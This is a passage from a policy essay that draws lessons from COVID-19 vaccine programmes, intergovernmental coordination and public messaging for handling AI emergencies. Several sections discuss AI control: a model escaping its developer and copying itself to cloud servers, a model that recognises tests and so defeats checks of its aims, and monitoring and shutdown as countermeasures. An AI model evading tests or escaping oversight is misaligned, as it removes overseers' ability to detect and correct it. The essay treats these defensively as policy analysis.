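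All six candidates eventually won approval somewhere, one after a redesign. If their chances had been independent and 30% each, the odds against all six succeeding would have been more than 1,000 to one. Either the early estimates were too low or the candidates succeeded for a shared reason.

The likely benefits justified a lot of waste. In June 2020 Bingham's team expected to spend about £5 billion by the end of 2022, and officials estimated the economic benefit of ending the pandemic at between £10 billion and £200 billion. The spending was therefore worthwhile if the chance of success was above 50% on the lowest estimate, or 2.5% on the highest. Bingham thought these estimates were mostly speculation, but even the lowest supported the programme if seven candidates together had a 68% chance of success. The loss from failure would also have been less than £5 billion, because some payments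 depended on approval.

### Australia's slow supply

Australia backed several vaccines too. By November 2020 it had agreements for four, but in December it abandoned the University of Queensland's because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests. In April 2021 the government advised people under 50 to have Pfizer's vaccine rather than AstraZeneca's, which had caused rare blood clots. But AstraZeneca's was the one Australia could make at home, the first Pfizer order had covered only five million people, and the fourth vaccine, Novavax's, arrived late.

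The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet also blames slower approval, more energetic buying by other governments and a lack of domestic manufacturing. Vaccination began in late February 2021, but the share of adults with two doses did not reach 70% until 20 October, well into the long Delta lockdowns. The inquiry estimated the direct cost of the extra lockdowns at A$31 billion (about £17 billion), more than three times what Bingham's team had first expected to spend in the UK, which has over twice Australia's population. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a judgement about which lockdowns a faster programme would have prevented, and it leaves out indirect costs such as lost schooling.

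Australia's mistake was more about how many doses it secured of each vaccine than how many vaccines it backed. A government that backs several candidates should work out how many people it could protect if its preferred one failed, and in early 2021 Australia's other vaccines would have covered far too few.

### Criticisms of the vaccine programmes

Bingham got the job without an open competition. She knew Johnson from university, and her husband was a Treasury minister. Officials examined her investments before appointing her, and she left several boards. Her firm agreed not to trade in vaccine companies until a year after she left the taskforce. Slaoui had sat on the board of Moderna, which Warp Speed was funding. Conflicts like these are hard to avoid, because people who understand an industry have usually worked in it. Governments can limit the damage by setting strict rules on investments,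 by publishing declarations of interests, and by leaving the final decision to someone else, as Britain did.

Britain's purchases of protective equipment show what can go wrong when a government hurries without enough expertise. Hallett found that it had wasted the equivalent of €11 billion on defective or unused equipment, according to The Irish Times' *UK wasted €11bn on defective or unused PPE during pandemic* (2026). She called the "VIP lane", which fast-tracked offers from ministers' contacts, misguided and proposed a pool of officials trained in emergency buying (Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026)). This waste differs from spending on a failed vaccine candidate, because an expert could have rejected some of the masks, but nobody could have known beforehand that the vaccine would fail.

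Auditors do not always draw this distinction. BCG Henderson Institute's *The Institutionalization of Excellence* defends the Dutch health ministry, which an auditor criticised for irregular spending of more than €5 billion. Most of the problem was missing paperwork, such as receipts for deliveries. Bingham complained that Britain's National Audit Office had distracted her team by starting an audit in August 2020, before the team had signed final contracts. She preferred a quick review by Richard Sykes, a former head of GSK. Sykes was well qualified and finished within weeks, but Bingham had chosen him herself. It would be better for auditors to hire such experts and keep their early requests short.

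Rich countries bought most of the early doses. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any vaccine. Bingham herself criticised Western governments for hoarding, and thought that delay in setting up COVAX, the scheme to supply poorer countries, had led to deaths.

Governments planned supply better than uptake. By July 2021 almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose, but Hallett found that rates were lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities, and that there was confusion about who was eligible. She also found that the scheme for people injured by vaccines did not support them well enough.

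Britain has not kept all the capacity it built. Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025) cites Dix's evidence that a planned national manufacturing centre had failed. After Hallett's report came out in April 2026, Keir Starmer (2026), then prime minister, listed manufacturing among the areas needing further work.

### What became of Britain's AI taskforce

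In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it said was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. The government did set up the two in similar ways. The Foundation Model Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor from outside government who reported to the prime minister, and he recruited specialists from AI companies and universities.

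The Vaccine Taskforce had one measurable aim, to get a vaccine to the people who needed it by the end of the year if possible. The AI taskforce was instead supposed to make AI safer, build up British expertise and help public services use the technology. It narrowed its work to safety, became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and that November turned into what is now the AI Security Institute. Britain therefore used the structure of a unit that had bought vaccines to create one that measures the threat from AI.

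A closer equivalent would choose several defences, fund them all at the same time and make sure hospitals and power companies adopted them. It would need strict rules on conflicts of interest, because many people who know how to defend against AI work for its developers or own shares in them.

### Project Glasswing

The closest AI equivalent of an emergency vaccine programme so far is Project Glasswing, which came from a company, Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Defenders had a head start of about two months before Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

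It is less clear how much defenders gained. A June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Better exploitation helps attackers directly. It helps defenders less because they mostly need to find and repair flaws, although a working attack does show them which flaws to fix first. Epoch's findings therefore support keeping Mythos from attackers more than they support expecting it to transform defence.

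Governments would also have to decide who gets early access, as they did with vaccines. The problem is smaller for software because a company can copy a repair to all its customers for almost nothing, while a vaccine dose protects mainly the person who receives it. But a repair protects only those who install it, and a hospital may delay installation because it can't switch off its systems. Planning for uptake would therefore matter as much as it did for vaccines in 2021.

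### Proving that software is safe

Formal verification can show, within limits, that a program has no flaws left, which finding flaws one at a time cannot do. An engineer states exactly what the program must never do and writes a mathematical proof that it never does it, and a simple checking program confirms every step. Suppose a program copies a customer's name into a space for 100 characters. It passes tests with names of 20 and 80 characters, but an attacker who enters 101 can overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. A proof would have to cover names of every length the program accepts, so the engineer would discover the problem.

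Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing flaws it found. Because the checker would reject a faulty proof, verification is one of the few defences that improve as AI does without requiring people to trust the AI's reasoning.

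People still have to choose the right property to prove. Some of the results cover only inputs up to a set size, or programs that do one thing at a time. A proof about memory errors does not stop an attacker who has stolen an employee's password, and 123 libraries are a tiny part of the software that hospitals and power companies use. Still, a government could pay for many more proofs now, starting with the most widely used code, without knowing whether or when an attack will come.

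### Which AI threats money can help with

Robertson (2023), in *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over*, drew on a meeting with Warp Speed's former leaders to suggest when a government should copy it. The problem should be obviously important and urgent, and the basic science should already exist. As a guide, he suggested at least level 5 on the nine-level scale that engineers use for a technology's readiness, which roughly means that its main parts have worked in realistic conditions. AI threats differ a great deal by this standard:

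| Threat | What money could speed up | What it could not solve |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using a widely available model | Repairs, proofs and replacement of old systems | Organisations that don't install the repairs |
| Theft of a model's weights | Better security at the developer | Recovering copies after a theft |
| A biological attack planned with AI | Tests, vaccines and protective equipment | Infections before a vaccine is ready |
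| A model that escapes its developer's control | Isolated computers, monitoring and faster shutdown | Making sure that a model's aims are safe |

Cyber defence fits the Warp Speed model best, because engineers already know how to repair and verify software and mainly need to do much more of it. Protection against theft also fits if governments and developers pay for it early. Biological defence could use the vaccine programmes almost unchanged, but people would still need other protection for months before even a very fast vaccine was ready.

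The comparison with vaccine programmes is weakest for controlling the models themselves. Engineers can build better barriers around a model, but nobody has a reliable way to establish that a highly capable model has safe aims. More money would fund more research but would not guarantee a result by a given date. Similarly, scientists have worked on an HIV vaccine for decades, and regulators have not approved one.

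Backing several methods would help less than the simple formula suggests, because they could fail for a shared reason, as in the vaccine calculation. A model that recognised when it was being tested could defeat many ways of checking its aims at once. Governments funding this research should therefore put some of the money into protections that work even if the model is deceptive, such as isolated computers and logs that it cannot alter.

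## Coordination between governments

A government can pay for isolated computers and secure logs on its own, but in a crisis it usually has to share decisions with other governments, including regional ones within its own country. In 2020, Australia's states ran the public hospitals and could close their borders, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each made their own public health rules.

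### Australia's National Cabinet

In March 2020 Scott Morrison, the Australian prime minister, set up National Cabinet, in which he met the leaders of the six states and two territories. It replaced arrangements that had become "fossilised", according to the Commonwealth COVID-19 Response Inquiry. The leaders quickly agreed to limit gatherings and to quarantine people arriving from abroad in hotels. The states had most of the staff and expertise, so the people who made these decisions could also carry them out.

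Australia's National Cabinet could not bind its members, because each state kept its own legal powers. From May 2020 the states' responses reasonably diverged. States with few cases returned almost to normal, while others had long lockdowns. The leaders agreed on a four-step reopening plan in July 2021, but the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet notes that they had to revise it within a month because of the Delta variant. States then reopened on their own terms, and Western Australia kept its border closed until March 2022. The inquiry panel thought the lack of consensus led people to question the evidence behind the rules.

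The panel still recommended using National Cabinet or something similar in the next pandemic. It wanted governments to agree beforehand on who is responsible for what and which triggers would activate and deactivate the body. This would help most at the start of a crisis. By 2021 the leaders disagreed about how much risk to accept, which a clearer division of duties would not have settled.

### Mistrust among the UK's four governments

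Boris Johnson thought that regular meetings with the leaders of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland would make the UK look like "a kind of mini EU", according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). He left most of these meetings to Michael Gove, a senior minister. The other leaders mostly found Gove constructive, but he could not commit Johnson to anything. The only place they could regularly deal with Johnson himself was COBR, the emergency committee, which did not meet between 11 May and 21 September 2020. In those months all four governments were deciding how to lift the first lockdown. In May the UK government gave the others one day's notice that it was changing its slogan from "stay at home" to "stay alert".

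Some UK ministers suspected that Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, chose different rules to promote independence. She suspected Johnson of using the pandemic to promote the Union. The inquiry saw no evidence that either government let politics affect its pandemic decisions, but the suspicion made it harder for them to work together.

The UK's four chief medical officers worked together more easily than their political leaders did. They had met about 274 times by February 2022, and England's, Chris Whitty, could not recall a significant disagreement. The health ministers also spoke every week and trusted one another. Specialists can keep information moving between governments whose leaders are barely speaking, although they cannot decide when a country should reopen.

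### When different rules helped

Different rules made sense where infection levels differed. Hallett praised Scotland's local restrictions in autumn 2020, for example, though several Scottish councils complained that they had little or no say in them. Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, similarly called the UK government "insufficiently consultative".

Having different rules in different places worked badly when people could avoid the stricter ones by crossing a border. The UK government controlled international travel, but Scotland and Wales set their own quarantine rules, and a traveller could land in England to avoid stricter ones. Most people flying to or from Wales used English airports. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, said he "simply had to do whatever the UK Government decided", although he disagreed with its travel policy almost throughout.

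Johnson proposed putting the UK government in charge of any future pandemic response in all four nations. Hallett preferred to let the rules differ between the nations and have the four leaders meet regularly once COBR hands over to longer-term arrangements. The events of autumn 2020 support her view, because under Johnson's plan Scotland would have had to follow a UK government that was acting too late. Central control might have worked better under a more cautious prime minister, but nobody can count on having one. In its response to Hallett's report, the UK government wrote that politicians in a crisis must put the people they represent before political divides. Scheduled meetings would make that easier for leaders who dislike each other.

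### Should federal AI law override state law?

The United States has a similar dispute over AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford.

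Scotland's reason for local rules mostly does not apply to containing an AI model, because customers in every state may be using the same model over the internet. If California orders a developer to delete an escaped model's files while federal investigators order it to preserve them to help trace the copies, the federal order should prevail.

Stopping states from acting at all would be riskier. In March 2020 American governors ordered people to stay at home, and the federal government never did. If the federal government hesitated over a dangerous model, a state with its own emergency powers could act first. Congress could therefore let a federal emergency order override conflicting state orders only until the federal order expires, and leave state orders in force where there is no federal one. State reporting laws should continue to apply throughout, since a second office receiving the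 same report does little harm.

### The international alarm in January 2020

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, set out how the world should learn of a dangerous outbreak. This is how they worked for COVID-19:

| Step | Rule in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A state notifies WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency | WHO staff found a Wuhan press release on 31 December |
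| Verification | The state gives WHO at least a first reply within 24 hours | WHO asked on 1 January, and China provided information on 3 January |
| Advice | A committee of outside experts advises WHO's director-general | The experts were split on 22 and 23 January and agreed on 30 January |
| Declaration | The director-general decides | He declared an emergency on 30 January |
| Response | WHO makes recommendations, which states may ignore | Most governments waited |

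The committee could only advise for or against declaring an emergency. In its first meetings, several members thought it was too early to declare one, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Such a level might have allowed WHO to warn governments a week sooner.

The declaration also did not commit governments to anything. WHO advised against travel restrictions, but within days Australia and the United States barred most foreign travellers coming from China. Australia's decision looks better in hindsight than WHO's advice, given how well islands that closed their borders did.

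Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in 2026 that WHO could not coordinate the COVID-19 response because it had no enforcement powers and governments had already weakened it. This is true, but stronger powers would not have helped much unless governments had first agreed what they had to do when WHO raised an alarm.

### What governments have changed since

In 2021 the Independent Panel proposed letting WHO publish outbreak information without the affected government's approval and send investigators at short notice. It also wanted WHO to declare emergencies as a precaution, using published criteria, and to tell countries that same day what to do.

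WHO's members adopted only part of this. In 2024 they amended the regulations to add the "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, and to require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the regulations. The committee had instead wanted a level below the existing one. The new level does not oblige governments to take any particular measure, and the amendments do not give WHO the right to enter a country that refuses its investigators. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for most countries. The United States rejected them and left WHO in January 2026.

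WHO members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It expressly denies WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccine mandates. It could not open for signature until members had adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines companies make from them. It then needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Chatham House criticises the agreement for either omitting commitments on vaccine sharing and funding or making them non-binding.

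Negotiators took more than five years after the first alarm to get this far, even though governments have cooperated on infectious disease since the nineteenth century. A treaty on AI emergencies could easily take as long.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading models, have taken a first step. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be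 involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) noted that no written statement included this agreement.

The incident channel could be the most useful of these steps. If an escaped American model broke into Chinese hospitals' computer systems, Chinese officials might think the US government was attacking. US officials would want to correct them within hours, and the channel would let them do so even if the two countries agreed on nothing else about AI.

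Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, began promoting a broader, global deal in September and presented Britain as an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In November he named it the Manchester Compact and said Britain would seek it while chairing the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute was to publish proposed standards before the G20 met in Miami.

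Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so it is a better place to start than a group of allies. But G20 declarations are not legally binding and require consensus, so Britain may have to choose between a vague text that everyone signs and a precise one that some refuse.

The British government also plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting makes sense for detailed technical standards, because companies would otherwise face different ones in every country. It makes less sense for incident reporting, because Britain could pass a simple reporting duty now, adjust it later, and show other governments that it works.

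### What an AI alarm would need

The disease alarm suggests that an AI alarm would need someone to report an incident, someone to verify it, a declared level of danger and an agreed consequence.

Developers would usually report first, to their own governments. The system should also accept reports from victims, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. Evaluation agencies could verify the reports. Nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of these agencies in November 2024, without China. Chatham House recommends expanding the network's mandate so that it can host rapid-response teams, beginning with allies that already share intelligence. The network is a sensible choice because its members have tested models together, but the United States and China would still need a separate arrangement.

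For the levels and consequences, governments could begin with something as simple as this:

| Level | Example | Agreed consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A model gets past a barrier during a test | The developer's government sends the others a technical description within three days |
| Alert | Copies of a model may be running abroad | Governments ask cloud companies to search for them |
| Emergency | Two agencies confirm copies outside anyone's control | Each government orders shutdowns under its own law and preserves the records |

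Bank regulators already link levels to consequences. After the 2008 financial crisis, they began scoring the largest international banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Regulators can calculate a bank's score from its accounts, but judging an AI incident would depend much more on opinion. At least for the lower levels, one agency should be able to issue an alert without waiting for a committee to agree.

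Suppose a model escaped from a British developer and copied itself to a cloud company's computers in Singapore. British officials would send Singapore the account details and a description of the model's network traffic, but not the model itself. The cloud company would look for a match, and Singapore's government would confirm it and order a shutdown. The two governments could agree on this procedure without waiting years for a global treaty.

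Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that leaders can sign them quickly. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. Drafting early takes little effort and seems worth doing, but the research mostly concerns how lasting rules emerge after a crisis. Its closest case to an AI emergency is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Companies and cyber agencies shared information informally, and a researcher stopped the spread by buying an internet domain. The response was quick, but the responders were also lucky that the software had such a simple off switch.

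### Would rivals hide incidents?

A government may hide an AI incident because a report would embarrass it, reveal how advanced its models are or invite sanctions. Reporting a disease outbreak can also harm the country that reports it. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain had suspended flights from six countries in the region.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a government C and brings it help worth B. If it stays silent, other countries find out with probability q, and it then suffers the same cost plus a penalty P for having hidden the incident. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

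C − B < q × (C + P)

Suppose a government would lose 100 if an incident became known, and another 50 if it were caught hiding it. If the chance of discovery is 50% and no one offers help, it loses 100 by reporting and 75 on average by staying silent, so it stays silent. It would report if others offered help worth 30, because it would then lose only 70 by reporting. It would also report if the chance of discovery rose to 80%, because it would then lose 120 on average by staying silent. Ministers do not calculate like this, but the example shows what an agreement could change. Governments could promise technical help and no automatic sanctions for prompt reports, and they could get better at detecting incidents themselves.

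Detection is the harder part. An outbreak eventually fills hospitals in other countries, but an AI accident inside a laboratory's own computers may leave no sign visible to outsiders. Chatham House suggests that third parties could watch AI systems' public behaviour for unusual patterns, much as financial regulators monitor markets, but admits that this would give only a partial view. Monitoring that detected only the incidents affecting other countries' computers would still be useful, since foreign governments can help with those.

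A hotline also fails if nobody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel between technical staff might be more likely to keep working during a political quarrel, as the British chief medical officers' meetings did. China and the United States could test such a channel with a monthly practice message.

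## Public information and trust

Officials have to ask their own public for help openly, though they can warn another government in private. In March 2020 the British government asked almost everyone to stay at home, and most people did. Over the next two years, governments found that kind of cooperation harder to get, partly because of how they explained their rules and whether they followed the rules themselves.

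### "Stay at Home"

About 27 million people watched Boris Johnson announce the first lockdown on television. His communications director, Lee Cain, developed the slogan "Stay Home, Protect the NHS, Save Lives" with an outside agency and a few political advisers. Hallett cites polling in which 94% of the public had seen and clearly understood the message.

Some people followed the UK's stay-at-home slogan even when they had good reason to go out. The law let people leave home to get medical care or escape violence, but the campaign hardly mentioned these exceptions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the slogan may have given the impression that healthcare was closed, which contributed to fewer people going to hospital, even for heart attacks. NHS England had no part in writing the slogan, and a month into the lockdown it started its own campaign to bring patients back. The government took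 almost three weeks to tell victims of domestic abuse that they could still leave home. Fear of infection would have kept some patients away whatever the slogan was, so nobody knows how many the slogan itself deterred.

A warning about an AI model could have the same effect. If ministers told everyone to stop using a model, a hospital might switch off software its patients depended on. The first announcement should therefore name the most important exceptions, even if that makes it less catchy.

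Later slogans did worse. In May 2020 the UK government switched to "Stay Alert, Control the Virus, Save Lives". David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, told the inquiry that the slogan caused anxiety "but with no clear call to action". The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments refused to adopt it, but the UK government still advertised it in their nations. Scotland's campaign used the acronym FACTS for five precautions, and a 2021 study found only 1% of people could recall all five.

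Officials were also slow to update their messages. SAGE agreed in July 2020 that good ventilation was important, but the UK government did not add fresh air to its main slogan until March 2021.

### Law, advice and changing rules

In the spring of 2020, ministers told people in England to exercise no more than once a day, but the regulations set no such limit. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, confusion between law and advice undermined trust and compliance, and made some rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. By the autumn, limits on gatherings also differed between nations. England limited the number of people, while Scotland and Wales also limited the number of households and exempted younger children.

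Japan's government instead gave people a principle of avoiding closed spaces, crowded places and close contact. Hallett thought Britain could use this approach if its rules were simpler and changed less often. A principle like this suits advice better than law, because the police cannot fairly fine someone for entering a "crowded place" if the term is undefined.

In an AI emergency, every announcement should state what the law requires and who has to comply, and list officials' recommendations separately. Otherwise a company's lawyers would have to guess whether it was illegal to keep a model running.

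### Rule-breaking and false hope

Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer, resigned in April 2020 after twice visiting her second home during lockdown. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, kept his job after the press reported in May that he had travelled to Durham and Barnard Castle. In the days after the reports, a University College London study recorded a clear fall in English people's confidence in the UK government's handling of the pandemic. Scottish and Welsh people's confidence in their own governments fell far less. The trip is a more likely cause than the new slogan, which had come out two weeks earlier, though the slogan may have contributed.

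In late 2021 newspapers revealed that staff had held parties in 10 Downing Street during the restrictions. The police later fined Prime Minister Boris Johnson and his finance minister, Rishi Sunak. In a YouGov survey that December, 46% of people said they were unlikely to follow new restrictions over Christmas, and about a fifth of them blamed the government's own rule-breaking. Stated intentions are a weak guide to behaviour, but the government needed people's cooperation then because Omicron was spreading.

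The same problem would arise if ministers ordered businesses to stop using a model while their own departments kept using it. Some departments might have a good reason, such as finding the flaws that attackers were exploiting. The government would do better to announce those exemptions itself than to let a journalist discover them.

Johnson also promised too much. On 19 March 2020 he said Britain could "turn the tide" within 12 weeks, but England did not lift its last legal restrictions until 101 weeks later. On 16 December 2020 he was still assuring people that three households could meet at Christmas, but three days later he announced new restrictions for the worst-affected areas. Mark Drakeford, the Welsh first minister, had warned in July that the pandemic would not be over by Christmas. Hallett praised that caution because it prepared people for further restrictions.

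### Mandates and the loss of consent

New Zealanders mostly supported the early restrictions. In 2021 the government began to require vaccination for some jobs, and many employers added their own mandates. The first royal commissioners wrote that such measures "wore away at what had initially been a united wall of public support", according to Shepparton News. In February 2022 protesters occupied the grounds of Parliament for about three weeks. The commissioners described the occupation as the country's most significant civil unrest for some time, according to NZ Herald's *The Royal Commission of Inquiry into Covid-19 has released its first phase*.

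The second group of commissioners thought mandates were a valid measure but that governments should use them with great care. They found that ministers had not foreseen how long people would suffer for refusing vaccination. Jacinda Ardern told them that ministers had assumed people would return to work when the mandates ended. By July 2024, Neville reports, almost 25% of education workers who had declined vaccination were out of work, compared with 11% of those who had accepted it early. The two groups of workers may have differed in other ways, such as age, so the mandates may not explain the whole gap. But officials were not monitoring these workers, so they could not have noticed the gap.

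Mandates may also have made some people more wary of vaccines. Verian's *Life since the pandemic* (2024), a study of New Zealanders' attitudes, found that feeling pushed was a key cause of anxiety among some previously undecided people. Helen Petousis-Harris, a vaccine researcher at the University of Auckland, told the Science Media Centre that hesitancy had since spread to routine childhood vaccines. Immunisation rates have fallen since the pandemic, though disrupted health services could also be a cause.

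In Australia, participants in the inquiry's public consultation indicated that mandates, especially for vaccination, had damaged their trust more than anything else. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet adds that governments rarely published the advice behind restrictions or evidence that the restrictions were working. This gave people the impression that officials did not trust them to understand the information. Governments also limited what some expert advisers could say in public, which left less qualified commentators to explain the rules.

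The Australian panel concluded that many of the measures were "unlikely to be accepted by the population again" (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet). This prediction could be wrong, because people with a grievance are more likely to answer a consultation and Australia's planners had already misjudged what the public would tolerate. A deadlier disease might also change people's minds, but a government would be reckless to rely on that. People who resented pandemic orders may also be quicker to distrust an order to switch off an AI service.

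### Trust, honesty about uncertainty, and evidence

Reviewers tend to recommend trust, honesty and openness together, but a government can have one without the others. Countries where people trusted the government more before the pandemic had fewer infections, but ministers cannot build that trust quickly once a crisis begins. Honesty means telling people how sure officials are, and openness means publishing the evidence so that outsiders can check the reasoning. A minister could publish every model and still exaggerate what the models showed, or could admit to doubts while keeping the advice secret.

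Publishing only some of the evidence can mislead people. Britain released many of SAGE's papers during 2020 but was much less open about the economic and social advice ministers received. Hallett blamed this secrecy and the slogan "following the science" for misleading people about who made the decisions.

Fuller publication might also have helped people catch a mistake in New Zealand. The government's technical advisers thought the risk of under-18s spreading the virus was too low to justify requiring two vaccine doses for any job. Their advice never reached ministers, and a mandate covered 12- to 17-year-olds who worked or volunteered in schools. If officials had published the advice, a parent or head teacher could have pointed out the conflict. According to RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026), the commissioners recommended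 more openness about decisions, including publishing advice on how measures might affect human rights.

Governments may keep more trust by admitting uncertainty, though politicians often worry that people will ignore them if they do. Early in the pandemic Ardern called her government New Zealanders' "single source of truth". Petousis-Harris said this had backfired, because governments that project false certainty drive people to other sources. Ann John, who co-chaired a group of behavioural scientists advising the UK government, told Hallett's inquiry that admitting uncertainty makes later changes look less like U-turns.

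Experiments mostly support John. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts such as an unemployment figure. Some saw only the number, some also saw a range, and others saw the number with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, and mostly when the researchers used words instead of a range.

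Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) randomly gave 328 British adults either a confident government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked or one that admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those who had read the confident version lost more trust in the government and became less willing to get vaccinated.

Honesty can still have an immediate downside. In experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) compared vague reassurance about a vaccine with clear descriptions of its good or bad features. Describing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust.

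These results come from surveys, and people may react differently when they are frightened and have to act. But they suggest a sensible way to word an AI warning. An official could say that between 5% and 20% of hospitals probably use the vulnerable software, that testers are checking, and that the next update will come at six o'clock. That is better than saying the situation is under control. People also need some idea of when restrictions will end, as New Zealand's decision-makers told the commissioners (RNZ), and Johnson's 2021 reopening plan gave the public one.

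### When a warning helps attackers

Telling people how a virus spreads does not help it spread, but a detailed description of a software flaw can show criminals how to exploit it. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details once a fix is ready. Attackers can still find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. AI makes that comparison faster, so users have less time to install the fix.

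Secrecy can also fail before a fix is ready. In October 2026, word leaked of two critical flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI models in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Within five days of the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (October 2026).

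It is hard to know whether the precautions prevented worse attacks. But website owners could limit access without knowing exactly how the flaws worked, so a warning can be useful even without technical details. Anyone who keeps a flaw secret should have such a warning ready in case of a leak.

Cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, presents a slower version of the problem. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which did not announce a pause. They wrote that they had restricted access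 to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on cryptography, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure without slowing the research, because no one can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If the companies stopped the research, researchers elsewhere might find the same weaknesses before defenders knew about them.

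The case for a pause is that organisations can take years to replace a cryptographic method, so a leak would do damage for much longer than the PHP leak did. But a pause would help only if they used the time to start replacing the weak methods, which also requires research. Goldwasser's position therefore seems better, provided the companies can keep the dangerous details secret. The NSA is also an awkward choice to supervise the work alone, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American systems.

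The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders cannot check this without seeing the findings. A few independent cryptographers could examine the findings in confidence and publish only whether they agree with the companies.

### What to publish, and when

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can break into widely used hospital software. Most of what the public needs to know would not help an attacker:

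| When | What to publish or share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Which services are at risk, what people should do, how sure officials are, and any legal orders with their end dates | Everyone |
| When most hospitals have installed the repair, or on a date fixed at the start | How the flaw worked, the test results and the advice ministers received | Everyone |
| At once, in confidence | The working attack, ways around the model's safeguards and a list of unprotected hospitals | The software's maker, the cyber agency, chosen independent experts and a parliamentary committee cleared to see secrets |

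Officials need some judgement in applying "at once". If nobody else knows about the flaw and a repair is two days away, they could reasonably wait before naming the software. If attacks have begun or the news has leaked, they should publish the warning immediately, because silence would then mainly harm the hospitals.

The fixed date matters because officials can always find reasons to postpone publication. If they want more time, they should have to persuade someone outside the department, such as the parliamentary committee. The government could withhold material that would still help an attacker, but it should publish a summary and say what it has left out. Developers would separately report the incident to their regulators under whatever law applied.

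### Who speaks for the government

Independent medical or scientific advisers stood beside ministers at most of Johnson's press conferences. Cain told the inquiry that people trusted the advisers more because they were not political. Anthony Costello, a professor of global health, worried that always appearing with the prime minister would make them look less independent. Hallett thought the benefit outweighed that risk. Two of the advisers, Chris Whitty and Patrick Vallance, resisted pressure to appear at a press conference on 25 May 2020, the day Cummings defended his trip.

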